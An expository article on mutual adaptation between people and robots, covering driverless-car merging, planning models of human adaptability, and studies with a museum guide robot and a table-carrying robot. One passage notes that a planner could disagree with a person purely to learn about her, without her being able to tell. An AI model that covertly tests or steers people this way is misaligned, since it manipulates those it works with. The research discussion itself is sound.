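# Mutual adaptation between people and robots over repeated encounters, and responsibility for the habits it changes

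## Repeated encounters between a person and a robot

In mutual adaptation, a person and a robot who meet repeatedly each change how they act because of the other. It occurs wherever people share a task or a space with the same machine for weeks or months, such as on assembly lines, in care homes and on public roads. For human-robot teams, the definition in *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* requires at least two parties to change their behaviour or their mental models at the same time. Drivers and driverless cars also adapt to each other, though they are not a team.

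For example, a commuter drives the same stretch of motorway every morning, and at one on-ramp a driverless car has to merge into her lane. On the first day the car starts to move over, and she brakes to let it in. Within two weeks she notices that it drops back whenever she holds her speed, so she holds it more often, and by the end of the second month she never yields to it. When a human driver later tries to merge there, she closes the gap on them too.

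The commuter is hypothetical, and few real drivers are in her position for now. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that Waymo had carried passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but stopped in November 2026 after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. The reason was a series of incursions into construction zones, not other drivers' habits. Waymo still offers rides on city streets, where drivers also have to work out who goes first. Drivers don't need to meet the same vehicle each time, since they can learn the same thing from any car that runs the same software.

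### Three timescales

An encounter is one bounded meeting between a person and a robot, such as a single merge. The commuter's braking on the first morning is a reaction within one encounter. It takes a second or two, and any car that moved into her lane would have caused it. Her decision to hold her speed is a changed strategy, which she forms more slowly, between encounters, and brings to the next one. Her behavior toward the human driver is carry-over, a habit that persists when the robot is absent, and it takes longer still to form.

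The second of these changes is easy to produce in an experiment. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had people play 20 rounds of an online driving game against a virtual self-driving car at a one-lane bridge. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, less one cent for every two seconds they took to reach the other side. For a control group of 18, the self-driving car followed a cautious rule and backed off the bridge whenever the participant drove onto it out of turn. People usually discovered this after a few rounds and then tended to take advantage of it at every opportunity. One wrote afterwards, "I would go no matter what". Only 32% of the group called their own driving fair, while 91% called the car's driving fair. The game paid for speed and could not hurt anyone,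 so it probably exaggerates how readily people would do this on a road, but it does show them using what they learned in one encounter in the next.

Data from real traffic are consistent with this kind of adaptation but don't prove it. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human drivers, using recordings of the same traffic. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. Gaps below 5 metres, the most dangerous ones, were rarer in front of Waymo cars (9.1% of cut-ins against 14.4%). Some drivers may exploit a car that they know will give way. Others may have adjusted without noticing, because the car brakes so reliably that a shorter gap carries less risk. Either way, they would have learned this from earlier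 encounters or from hearsay. But each recording lasts about nine seconds, so the data compare groups of drivers rather than following individuals over repeated encounters. Alhuraish and colleagues add that Waymo cars keep a larger following distance, which may create the room for short cut-ins.

Researchers disagree about whether drivers exploit automated cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews several field studies, one of which found drivers merging abruptly in front of automated cars. The researchers in another study doubted this and held that drivers respond to their own trust in the technology, whatever the car does. If they are right, a news story could change the commuter's behaviour as much as forty mornings of meeting automated cars at the ramp. A third study in the review found more aggressive driving only among people who were already moderate or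 aggressive drivers.

Much less is known about habits that outlast the robot's presence. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) gives a reason to expect them to depend on exposure. If someone rarely meets robots, a shift in her autonomy during a short interaction is probably reversible, whereas a companion robot that makes suggestions at home for months may gradually structure her routines. That argument concerns dependence on helpful machines and extends to a driver's manners only by analogy. Direct evidence would require following the same people for a long time, but according to *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), most studies of robots in public places look at isolated encounters or pool the behaviour of different users. Short studies can also mislead, because people's early behaviour around a new technology often differs substantially from the pattern they settle into. *How Does Delegation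 in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) gives this as the reason for bringing blind participants back to a navigation robot for three sessions over three weeks, a long period in a field where most evaluations last a few hours.

### How a robot plans around a person

Engineers describe all this in the vocabulary of planning. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the two cars. An *action* is what either party does next, such as steering or braking. A *reward* is a number that scores each moment according to the aims that designers have given the robot. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each situation. People have policies too in this sense, though nobody has written them down. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, express the robot's problem as a search for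 the policy with the highest expected total reward, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_R(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t)\;\middle|\;\pi_R, \pi_H\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at moment $t$, $a^R_t$ and $a^H_t$ are the robot's and the human's actions, $\pi_R$ and $\pi_H$ are their policies, and $r_R$ is the robot's reward. The sum is the total reward over $T$ moments, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over whatever is uncertain, especially what the person will do. The robot controls only $\pi_R$. It has to estimate $\pi_H$ and can change it only through what the person sees the robot do.

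An example shows how the formula works. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives a simulated robot car a reward with two terms. At every moment the car loses points equal to the human driver's speed, and it loses ten more if the cars collide. This reward was meant to make the driver slow down, and a commercial car would have other aims. Suppose that an encounter has four moments, and that the commuter travels at speed 3 when she holds her course and at speed 1 when she yields. If the robot merges and she yields, it loses 4 points. If she refuses to yield, it loses 12 points plus, say, a one-in-ten chance of a collision, which makes 13 on average. If she yields eight times in ten, the robot loses an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 13 = 5.8 points by merging. It would lose 12 by staying out of her lane, so it should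 merge.

However, the robot cannot observe the "eight times in ten". It has a *belief*, a set of probabilities over the things it cannot observe, which it revises as it watches. Suppose a yielding driver brakes nine times in ten and a pushing driver twice in ten, and the robot starts by treating the two as equally likely. If the commuter fails to brake one morning, the robot's probability that she is a pushing driver rises from 50% to about 89%.

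A mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP) is a planning model for situations of this kind. The next state depends only on the present state and actions, and the robot sees part of the state and has to infer the rest. Sagheb and colleagues include two hidden quantities in the state, along with the positions of the cars. One is the person's current strategy, $z$, such as yielding or pushing ahead. The other is her response rule, $\phi$, which determines how she picks her next strategy after seeing what the robot does, and which changes more slowly. Nikolaidis and colleagues include only one hidden quantity, the person's adaptability, which is the probability that she switches to the strategy the robot is showing. Because the hidden quantities are part of the state, a good policy sometimes includes actions that are worth taking for the information alone. For example, a car might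 drift a little towards the lane line to find out whether the commuter lifts her foot off the accelerator.

### One-way and mutual adaptation

In one-way adaptation, the robot adjusts to the person, but its planner assumes she won't change. For example, a merging car could learn that the commuter brakes late and start its merge earlier the next day. In mutual adaptation, the planner also predicts how she will change, such as that a tight merge today will make her less likely to yield tomorrow.

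Nikolaidis and colleagues describe one-way adaptation as a relationship between a leader and an assistant, in which the robot takes the person's reward as its own, works out her preferences and follows them. Their mutually adapting robot keeps its own reward, because a robot may have information that the person lacks. It guides people who are willing to adapt and gives way to those who are not. In their experiments with cooperative physical tasks, teams did better with the mutually adapting robot than with the one-way robot, and people trusted the two about equally. In less cooperative settings, the two rewards can conflict. When a robot car meets another driver at an on-ramp, for example, its reward may rise because the driver's falls.

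A planner that treats every encounter as the first will mispredict a person who remembers. It predicts the commuter's response from the current situation alone, so it expects her to brake when the car noses over. But her response also depends on what she has seen before, including many mornings on which the car backed off. The planner therefore goes on putting the cost of merging at 5.8. If the chance that she yields has dropped to one in twenty, the true expected cost is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 13 = 12.55, and the car would do better to stay where it is. It still tries to merge every morning, and each failed attempt reinforces her refusal to yield. Sagheb and colleagues tested a planner with this flaw, a Stackelberg model in which the robot moves first and the person gives the best reply. It started afresh at each encounter, and its influence on drivers faded over 36 encounters. A more recent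 proposal, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), also starts from the premise that people eventually exploit or ignore a robot whose behaviour they can predict.

Linking the encounters can change how people behave. Cooper and colleagues had a second group of 37 people face a car whose behaviour depended on the previous round. If the participant had forced it off the bridge, in the next round it drove onto the bridge first and crossed slowly, delaying the participant. Most of those who had tried pushing ahead stopped after a few rounds. The car also sounded its horn to signal retaliation, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the horn from that of the slow driving, though participants' comments suggest the slow driving was responsible.

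### Influence and side effects

Sagheb and colleagues define influence relative to an initial policy for the robot and a baseline policy for the person. A new robot policy is influential if it earns the robot a higher expected total reward than the initial policy did, and if the person responds to it with a policy different from her baseline. In the commuter's first week, both conditions hold, because she brakes where she would have driven on and the car gets its place in the lane. In the second month, only the second condition holds. The car has changed her behavior but earns less reward as a result, so by this definition it has not influenced her.

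Other researchers measure influence by removing the robot and checking whether the person's behaviour changes, or by measuring how far she departs from her normal behaviour. Sagheb and colleagues deliberately define it more narrowly because, they argue, not every departure is meaningful. Their definition is sensible for building a planner, since it gives the planner something to maximise. It is less suited to working out what the robot has done to the commuter, because it excludes the change that other drivers will notice most. It also sets no condition about the person's interests, so a robot that helps her and a robot that bullies her can both satisfy it.

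In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that a robot's objective does not cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. The standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase stands on the shortest path.

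*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives a second example that qualifies that wording. An agent whose objective is to make an omelette has to break some eggs, even if the objective doesn't mention them. The commuter's braking on the first morning is like breaking the eggs, because the car cannot merge unless somebody makes room. Her later treatment of every merging driver is more like breaking the vase, since the task doesn't require it.

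The comparison holds only up to a point, because a person's habits, unlike a vase in the robot's way, can be both a tool for the robot and a side effect of its work. The reward in Sagheb and colleagues' simulator covers speed and collisions, so a participant who went home a more aggressive driver would not have lowered it. Their long-term planner does represent her response rule $\phi$, but the reward still depends only on the physical state. The reward therefore favors shifting her rule only when that slows her down or prevents a crash.

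Some side effects are welcome. If a patient robot made the commuter gentler with everybody, nobody would want to prevent it. *Be Considerate* (2021) accordingly treats avoiding side effects as a stand-in for what people really care about, which is avoiding harm to others. It is harder to decide which changes to attribute to the robot. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for learning agents, measures side effects as the deviation from a baseline state. Its researchers concede that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, which they leave aside. That omission is acceptable in an artificial grid world but not on a motorway, where the commuter chose to stop yielding and might have become a pushier driver anyway.

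Her case raises two questions. The first is how a robot can model a person's adaptation and make use of it when it observes only her actions, which its own behaviour keeps changing. The second is whether the robot, or the company that built and runs it, is responsible for the resulting change in habit. Progress on the first question makes the second harder to avoid. If a company's planner predicts that a merge today will make a driver less willing to yield next month, the company can hardly claim that it did not foresee the change.

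## How people change as they get used to a robot

By the end of her second month, the commuter can tell from a small drift towards the lane line that the car is about to merge, and she judges gaps better than she did. The car is no longer a novelty to her. She may trust its brakes more, and she now leaves it to the car to avoid a collision. In a record of her driving, each of these changes would look like yielding less often, but a robot that plans around her needs to know which of them it is seeing. If the car starts to behave differently, much of what she learned about predicting it will no longer apply, while her better judgement of gaps will still help her with whatever she meets at the ramp.

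### Learning the robot and learning the task

Learning to predict a robot means working out what its movements signal. The clearest account comes from the six blind participants, aged 18 to 69, in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, who used a navigation robot in a museum once a week for three weeks. In each session, they walked set routes for about an hour, holding the handle of the suitcase-shaped robot as it steered itself. When people or objects blocked the way, the robot stopped and described the obstacle through a speaker worn around the user's neck. Actors staged some of the blockages without the participants' knowledge, and the museum's ordinary crowds caused others.

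A 66-year-old woman noticed that the robot would back up a little, edge forward and turn before it moved off again. By the second week she took this to mean that it was searching for a path, so she waited. Learning of this kind should reduce needless interventions. A 24-year-old woman did intervene less often, after 71% of the robot's seven alerts in the first week and 39% of its 28 alerts in the third. But a single blockage could set off several alerts, and the crowds varied from day to day, so her rate could have dropped without any learning. The interviews are better evidence of learning here than the rates.

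Skill at a task is hard to separate from knowledge of the robot, because people usually acquire both in the same session. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) studied how a person and a robot learn together. In a computer simulation, 24 people each worked with a virtual robot to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift large rocks and break them. The participant could move only small ones but had a better idea of which rocks would fall. Each pair played one level five times and then a harder level three times. The robot learned by trial and error which of three tactics to use, and the researchers programmed it to try each in turn during the first three runs.

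After every run, participants rated how fluently the collaboration had gone. The ratings started high, fell in runs two and three, recovered in runs four and five, fell again in run six and then rose. In runs two and three the rocks stayed the same and only the robot's tactics changed, so the ratings probably fell because participants no longer understood the robot as well. In run six the level changed, and what they had learned about the rocks often no longer worked. Neither drop clearly has a single cause. The researchers think the tactics in runs two and three were harder to understand in any case, and the robot changed its tactics again once the new level began.

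A study could separate people's skill at the task from their knowledge of a particular robot by keeping the task the same and replacing the robot halfway through. What people lose after the switch would be knowledge of the old robot, and the rest would be skill. Van Zoelen and colleagues report that they could not tell which parts of a team's strategy came from the task and which from the particular participant. To get a baseline, they suggest pairing the robot with a simulated human that follows rules.

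### Trust, self-confidence and novelty

Trust is how far someone expects the robot to do its part when she relies on it, and self-confidence is how far she expects to manage without it. Both affect whether she relies on the robot, so a record of reliance alone cannot separate them. Questionnaires can ask about each separately, but the answers often rise and fall together. In the rubble experiment, participants' confidence in their strategy followed almost the same curve as their ratings of fluency, and the researchers did not analyse confidence further.

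The museum study separates them a little better. Over the three weeks, participants agreed more and more strongly that the robot, rather than they, should ask people to move or ask for help (p ≈ 0.001 for each statement). Their ratings of the robot's competence and reliability showed no consistent trend, and neither did their agreement that they could decide confidently how to act in difficult situations (p = 0.33). With six participants, the study could easily have missed a real change, and the ratings of the robot were favourable from the start, which left little room for a rise. Still, the pattern suggests that people handed over more to the robot without coming to think much better of it. Several said they did so simply because the robot's voice carried in a noisy hall and theirs did not.

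People use a new machine more than they need to because it is new, and their use falls to a steady level as the novelty wears off. A change to the machine can bring the interest back, which lets researchers test whether lost novelty explains a drop in use. If a person has stopped talking to a robot because the novelty has gone, a new voice should get her talking again for a while, but it shouldn't if she stopped because she learned that talking gets her nothing.

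The museum robot had a button that made it describe the surroundings aloud. The 66-year-old woman pressed it once in the first week, eight times in the second and four times in the third, and an 18-year-old woman pressed it twice, eight times and once. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from curiosity to purposeful use, and the older woman did say she had first pressed it just to try it out. But both women used it most in the second week, when the routes moved to a different floor of the museum, so they may have wanted more descriptions because the rooms were unfamiliar.

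Customers at a robot coffee stand also talked less on return visits. *RoboCafé in the Open* describes a robot arm that made drinks and held conversations in a university building. Over 12 days it took 148 orders from 108 customers, of whom 15 came back at least once. The robot answered a median of six utterances on first visits and 0.5 on return visits. Some conversation took place on 84% of first visits and half of return visits.

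Fading novelty would explain this, but so would several other things. Three customers made 22 of the 40 return visits, so the figures for returning customers mostly describe a few regulars. In the last week, the researchers ran only a version of the robot that kept to the order and did not start conversations. People who came with friends also prompted much more talk than people who came alone, regardless of their history with the robot. The researchers present the comparison as descriptive, not causal. One regular told the robot to stop speaking and then turned its speaker off, which looks more like a settled decision than boredom.

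### Deciding what to hand over

Which jobs people leave to the robot depends on all of these processes and on the circumstances of the day. In the museum, a participant whose way was blocked could speak to the people in front or press a button that made the robot say "Excuse me, please move." A second button made it ask for help. The researchers describe their delegation rate as a share of all the robot's alerts, but the published figures add up only as a share of the times the participant acted, and the counts calculated that way are small.

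| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 21 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| Man, 54 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Woman, 24 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 11 |
| Woman, 66 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 25 of 27 |
| Man, 69 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Woman, 18 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 |

A designer who concluded after one session that half of these people wanted to speak for themselves would have been wrong about two of the three. The 24-year-old woman said that in the first week she was so used to asking people to move that it didn't occur to her to use the robot. She was acting from habit and had not yet compared it with the alternative. The 54-year-old man said that he had grown used to the robot and come to trust it, though he still found his own voice adequate when only two or three people were in the way.

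The 21-year-old is a weaker example, although the researchers count him among those who came to rely on the robot. He said at the start that he had always wanted to do what sighted people do and saw no need for the robot if he could call out himself. He used it in the second week because the museum was loud and people often didn't hear him. A week later he spoke for himself on seven of eight occasions, much as he had predicted. He acted differently in a crowd than the first session suggested, but his preference had not changed.

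The study had no comparison group, and the staged obstacles changed each week, from a foam block to a pair of suitcases to a pushchair with a man beside it looking at his phone. The change in obstacles may explain some of the rise in delegation. To tell whether people had learned a preference or were reacting to the noise that day, a study would need to bring them back to a quiet hall after they had grown used to the robot in a loud one.

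People also differ in how much control they are willing to give up. In a later experiment, described in her 2025 doctoral thesis *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, van Zoelen gave people an interface for recording ways of working that had succeeded, so that an artificial teammate could use them again. Teams with the interface improved more over time than teams without it, though the advantage did not last in more complex situations. Participants with the interface also rated the collaboration much more favourably, but they began to order their teammate about, and the mutual adjustment that had developed in the other teams broke down in theirs.

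### Sudden switches or gradual drift

In her thesis, van Zoelen argues that co-adaptation happens in abrupt switches and "is not a gradual change of collaborative behavior". On her account, a person and a machine settle into a stable way of working and keep to it until something in the task or in the partner's behaviour prompts them to switch to another.

*Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* describes an experiment in which 18 students each crossed a field four times with a heavy robot on a leash. They started with 60 points, lost one every second, and gained ten for each hidden object they picked up on the way. Only the robot had information about where the objects were, and only the student could judge the route to the goal. An experimenter steered the robot by fixed rules, so that it followed when the student pulled the leash tight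 and headed for the next object when the leash hung loose. From the videos, the researchers identified 34 types of interaction, including ten stable situations, such as the human leading, 17 sudden adaptations, and two short negotiations by tugging on the leash. In one sudden adaptation, the robot drove over a participant's feet, and the participant immediately took over the search for objects.

The other five types were gradual. They included letting the robot do more over time and learning to predict what it would do, which the blind museum visitors also described. So the leash experiment supports the thesis but also qualifies it.

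In the rubble experiment, the researchers identified 23 patterns of behaviour, five stable and 18 sudden, but this does not show that most change was sudden. They had no category for slow change, and they counted kinds of pattern rather than how often each occurred. The robot was also switching tactics between runs, which would make anyone's behaviour change abruptly. Better evidence of sudden change is that participants' strategies did not develop steadily, and some people changed radically between runs or even within one. Of the 21 people in that part of the analysis, eight did not adapt to the robot, six learned to alternate between acting and waiting for it, and seven learned to steer it by hovering over the rock they wanted it to lift or break.

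The third experiment used a real robot arm that learned to pass objects to a person who was also doing a second task. Only six people took part. In three of the six pairs, the researchers judged that their setup had met all their requirements for learning together, such as a shared goal and mutual dependence. Van Zoelen adds that in the rubble and handover experiments, people and robots often could not keep a working pattern going for long.

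The question matters for planning because a robot may keep a single estimate of how a person responds and adjust it slightly after each encounter. Suppose the commuter brakes on eight mornings and refuses on the next two. A planner that averages the last ten mornings gives an 80% probability that she brakes on the eleventh. Another planner might assume that a yielding driver has a one-in-ten chance each morning of permanently becoming a pushing driver. With the braking rates assumed earlier (nine in ten and two in ten), its estimate is about 25%. If she has switched, the averaging planner's estimates will be too high for days, but if she was merely distracted on those two mornings, the second planner's estimate is much too low.

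Group averages can hide whether people change gradually or switch suddenly. If every driver on a route yields at first, and each morning one in ten of those still yielding stops for good, the share who yield falls smoothly to 90%, then 81%, then 73%, and to 35% after ten mornings, although no driver changed gradually. A declining average, such as the fading influence in Sagheb and colleagues' driving experiment, could come from either pattern. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at each person's record in order. A switch leaves an unbroken run of yielding followed by a run of refusals, while a drift leaves the two mixed, with refusals slowly becoming more common.

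The museum counts include an example resembling each. The 54-year-old man went from one occasion in five to every occasion within a week, while the 24-year-old woman went from none to one in five to about half. Three sessions are too few to be sure of the pattern even for these two people.

Both accounts may also be right, one about expectations and the other about behaviour. The commuter's expectation that the car will back off may rise a little every morning, but on any given morning she either brakes or doesn't. Gradual learning could then produce a sudden switch in her behaviour on the day her expectation crosses some threshold. Sagheb and colleagues' planner can represent this, since $z$ can jump while $\phi$ changes slowly. Nikolaidis and colleagues' adaptability, which they tested in repeated table-carrying trials, is a probability of switching, so it also predicts jumps.

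### How rarely researchers measure both sides

Few experiments could decide between these accounts, because few follow both partners for long enough. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on people working with AI systems, including robots. Seven studied adaptation on both sides, 12 studied people adapting to the system, eight studied the system adapting to people, and 23 used a single-shot design with no adaptation. Only 11 of the 50 looked beyond a single episode. The reviewers chose works to cover the range of mechanisms rather than to sample the whole literature, so these figures are a rough guide to how common such studies are.

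Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reported a higher figure in an earlier review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*. They searched for research published before January 2024 and classed 84% of the papers they selected as two-way adaptation. But they were looking for two-way adaptation, and they excluded papers that used the word "co-adaptation" while describing only a machine adjusting to a person. The 84% therefore reflects how well their filter worked, not how common two-way adaptation is in the field. Their counts are also inconsistent. Their selection process leaves 82 papers, but they describe their table as covering 77. Several of the studies in the table tested seven people or fewer.

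The time spans are short too. Van Zoelen and colleagues propose the term co-adaptation for changes over seconds to hours, which may not last, and co-learning for changes over hours to weeks that persist and may carry over to other settings. Co-evolution takes weeks to years. Under this scheme, the rubble experiment, in which the robot did learn, counts as co-adaptation because each participant finished it in one sitting. The museum study lasted three weeks, but its robot did not adjust to its users. The coffee robot was designed to remember people and greet them accordingly, but it relied on the email address they typed in and recognised only 16 of the 40 return visits. Its most frequent customer typed different gibberish every time, so the robot always greeted this person as a newcomer.

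## Estimating how willing a person is to adapt

A robot that meets someone for the first time, or fails to recognise a regular, doesn't know whether she will go along with what it is trying to do. It can find out by insisting and watching how she reacts, but insisting takes time and may annoy her. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, describe a planner that weighs the lost time and annoyance against the chance that she will change her mind. It uses their Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, which represents a person's willingness to change as a single number, her adaptability α.

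In the main example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either towards the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensor points forwards and needs a clear view of the exit, but someone who doesn't know this may prefer the other way. The table doesn't move while the two push in opposite directions.

### One number for a person's willingness

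The researchers call each way of doing the task a mode, meaning a rule that specifies what both partners do at every step. The table task has two modes, clockwise and counter-clockwise. The commuter's strategies of yielding and pushing ahead would be modes if they also specified what the car does.

At each step the person follows one mode and watches which mode the robot follows. If the two modes differ, she switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. With a small probability ε, she does something that fits neither mode, and the robot leaves its estimate of α unchanged for that step.

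The "bounded memory" in the model's name comes from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. The model assumes that a person considers only the last *k* steps. She takes the robot's mode to be the one it followed most often in those steps, and the model identifies her own mode in the same way. A step is a single push on the table, so a person with *k* = 3 remembers only the last three pushes and not how she and the robot carried the previous table.

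A short memory also keeps the calculation manageable. With two modes, the two partners' recent moves can form 4 histories if *k* = 1, 64 if *k* = 3 and 4,096 if *k* = 6, and the planner has to account for all of them. A long memory would also make the robot slow to detect that a person has changed.

The researchers assume that α stays the same throughout the task. They treat it as a trait that a person already has and that doesn't depend on what she comes to think of the robot.

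### How refusals change the estimate

The robot's belief about α covers five values, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which it starts by treating as equally likely. After a disagreement it watches what the person does next and revises the probability of each value:

$$b'(\alpha) \;\propto\; b(\alpha) \times \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if she keeps to her own way} \\ \alpha & \text{if she switches to the robot's way} \end{cases}$$

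Here $b(\alpha)$ is the old probability and $b'(\alpha)$ the new one, and the symbol $\propto$ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The first disagreement gives the robot no evidence about how willing the person is to adapt, because she made that move before she had seen what the robot was trying to do, so the robot can learn only from her second move onward.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from the experiments. Suppose the person's first refusal to adapt comes on her second move. The five probabilities, each 0.2 at the start, become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The average value of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This average matters most to the robot because it is the probability that she will switch at the next step. A second refusal lowers the average to 0.17.

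If she switches after one refusal, the probabilities become 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The average returns to 0.5, but the robot has ruled out both extremes, because someone with α = 1 would never have refused and someone with α = 0 would never have switched.

### When to stop insisting

To decide whether to go on insisting, the robot also needs to know what is at stake. Suppose that carrying the table the robot's way earns 10 points and the person's way earns 7, that the task ends as soon as the two agree, and that each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. If the robot gives way now, it earns 7. If it insists once more, the person switches with probability *m*, the average value of α, and the pair earn 10. Otherwise they lose a step, the robot gives way, and they earn 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Insisting is worthwhile when

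$$10m + 6.3(1-m) > 7,$$

that is, when *m* exceeds about 0.19.

| Refusals so far | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average (*m*) | Reward if the robot insists | Reward if it gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 8.2 | 7 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 7.2 | 7 |
| Two | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 | 6.9 | 7 |

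The robot therefore gives way after two refusals. This number depends heavily on the rewards. The robot would give way after one refusal if the person's way were worth 8, but only after four if the person's way were worth 5. If a designer exaggerates the advantage of the robot's way, the robot will persist for longer.

The example looks only one step ahead and assumes that the person won't switch at the same moment the robot gives way. The actual planner, a MOMDP, drops both simplifications and accounts for how each move will affect the task and the robot's later estimates. For the table task, it has 734 visible states and five values of α, for 3,670 combinations. An exact solution isn't feasible, so the researchers compute an approximate one in advance, and the robot looks up each move during the task.

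The same policy can therefore treat people very differently. In simulated runs, a person with α = 0 got her way after two steps, and one with α = 1 switched to the robot's way after one. A person with α = 0.75 disagreed with the robot for longer, but the robot estimated her α well and led her to its way of carrying the table.

In the experiments, the robot always started with its own way and kept to it until it had strong evidence that the person wouldn't adapt. The researchers point out that such a planner could also disagree with someone purely to learn about her. In a task with several stages, it might do this in a stage where disagreeing does little harm, even if she is already doing that stage in the best way, so that it can better predict her response in a stage that matters more. She would not be able to tell that the robot was testing her.

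### The table-carrying experiment

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues published the first version of the model and its main experiment in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers clicked buttons to choose a direction and watched videos of a robot called HERB turning the table with them. If they and the robot chose different directions, the table stayed still and they were told so in a message.

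The researchers wanted everyone to start out disagreeing with the robot, so they told people in the instructions that the table was already tilted slightly towards the worse position, which made that position look closer. They excluded anyone who still preferred the robot's way or who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 69 participants worked with one of three robots. One always stuck to its own way, one used the adaptability model, and one used cross-training, in which person and robot swap roles so that the robot can learn what the person prefers and then do it.

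With the adaptability model, 13 of 23 participants (57%) ended up carrying the table the robot's way, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone who worked with the insistent robot also adopted its way, since they couldn't finish the task otherwise.

Even though the cross-training robot was built to follow people, 26% of its partners abandoned the preference they had started with. Many participants evidently didn't hold their preference very strongly, which is unsurprising because the experimenters had suggested it only minutes earlier. Insisting for a while got about 30 more people in every hundred to switch, but the comparison is weaker evidence of how many would give up a preference they had formed themselves.

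The evidence on trust is weaker. Participants agreed more strongly that HERB was trustworthy when it used the adaptability model than when it always insisted, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the collaboration had gone. Trust ratings were also no worse than after cross-training, in a test that treated a drop of up to half a point on a five-point scale as no worse.

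The comments fit the ratings. A fifth of the people with the insistent robot had a negative opinion of it, and one called it "stubborn". About a quarter of those whose robot used the adaptability model said it had adapted to them. Several people who changed their minds made excuses for the robot, guessing, for example, that it couldn't move backwards.

An earlier pilot with 30 people, in which the planner assumed a memory of one step (*k* = 1), shows why the length of memory matters. In 23% of the runs, person and robot kept switching to each other's direction at the same time. Suppose that a person turns the table her own way twice while the robot turns it the other way. On the third step each switches to the other's direction, so they still disagree, and on the fourth she returns to her own. With *k* = 1, the planner compares this move only with the robot's previous one, which was in her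 direction. It therefore counts her move as a switch to the robot's mode, its estimate of α rises, and the robot tries to turn the table its own way again. With *k* = 3, the planner counts the fourth move as a refusal, because she also turned the table her own way in two of the last three steps. Some participants in the pilot were very dissatisfied with the robot, and the researchers used *k* = 3 for the main experiment.

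### What people learn from a robot that gives way

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa then asked whether people who at first refuse to adapt become willing later. Other research had found that people trust a robot more when it adapts to them, and the researchers expected this trust to make people more willing to adapt. They had 43 online workers carry the table four times with a robot that used the adaptability model. After the second time, they reset the robot's belief to make every value of α equally likely again.

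People who trusted the robot more at the start were more likely to adapt to it, and people who were more confident in themselves were less likely to. Trust also rose among those who refused to adapt, after the robot gave way to them (p < 0.001), but only three of these 23 people (13%) switched to the robot's way in the second half. Everyone who had adapted in the first half stayed with the robot's way. The share of people following it rose from 47% to 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.518).

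The refusers had also become more confident in their own ability to do the task (p = 0.033). The researchers think this explains the result, since these people had finished the task their own way and expected to be able to do it again. The robot's concession increased both their trust in the robot and their confidence in managing without its advice, which have opposite effects on their willingness to adapt.

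A different task gave similar results. In the hallway task, a person and HERB can pass each other only when they are on opposite sides. The researchers asked people which side they preferred and gave the robot the same preference. When 65 online workers did only this task, 48% moved to the other side. Another 58 people first carried the table twice and then did the hallway task, again with the robot's belief reset in between. Of those who had refused to adapt over the table, 79% also refused in the hallway, while only half of those who had adapted over the table adapted again.

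A person's adaptability in one task predicts her adaptability in another (p = 0.028), but it explained only about 12% of the variation between people. A robot that carried its estimate over from the table to the hallway would have been roughly right about the people who refused to adapt at the table, but no better than chance about those who adapted.

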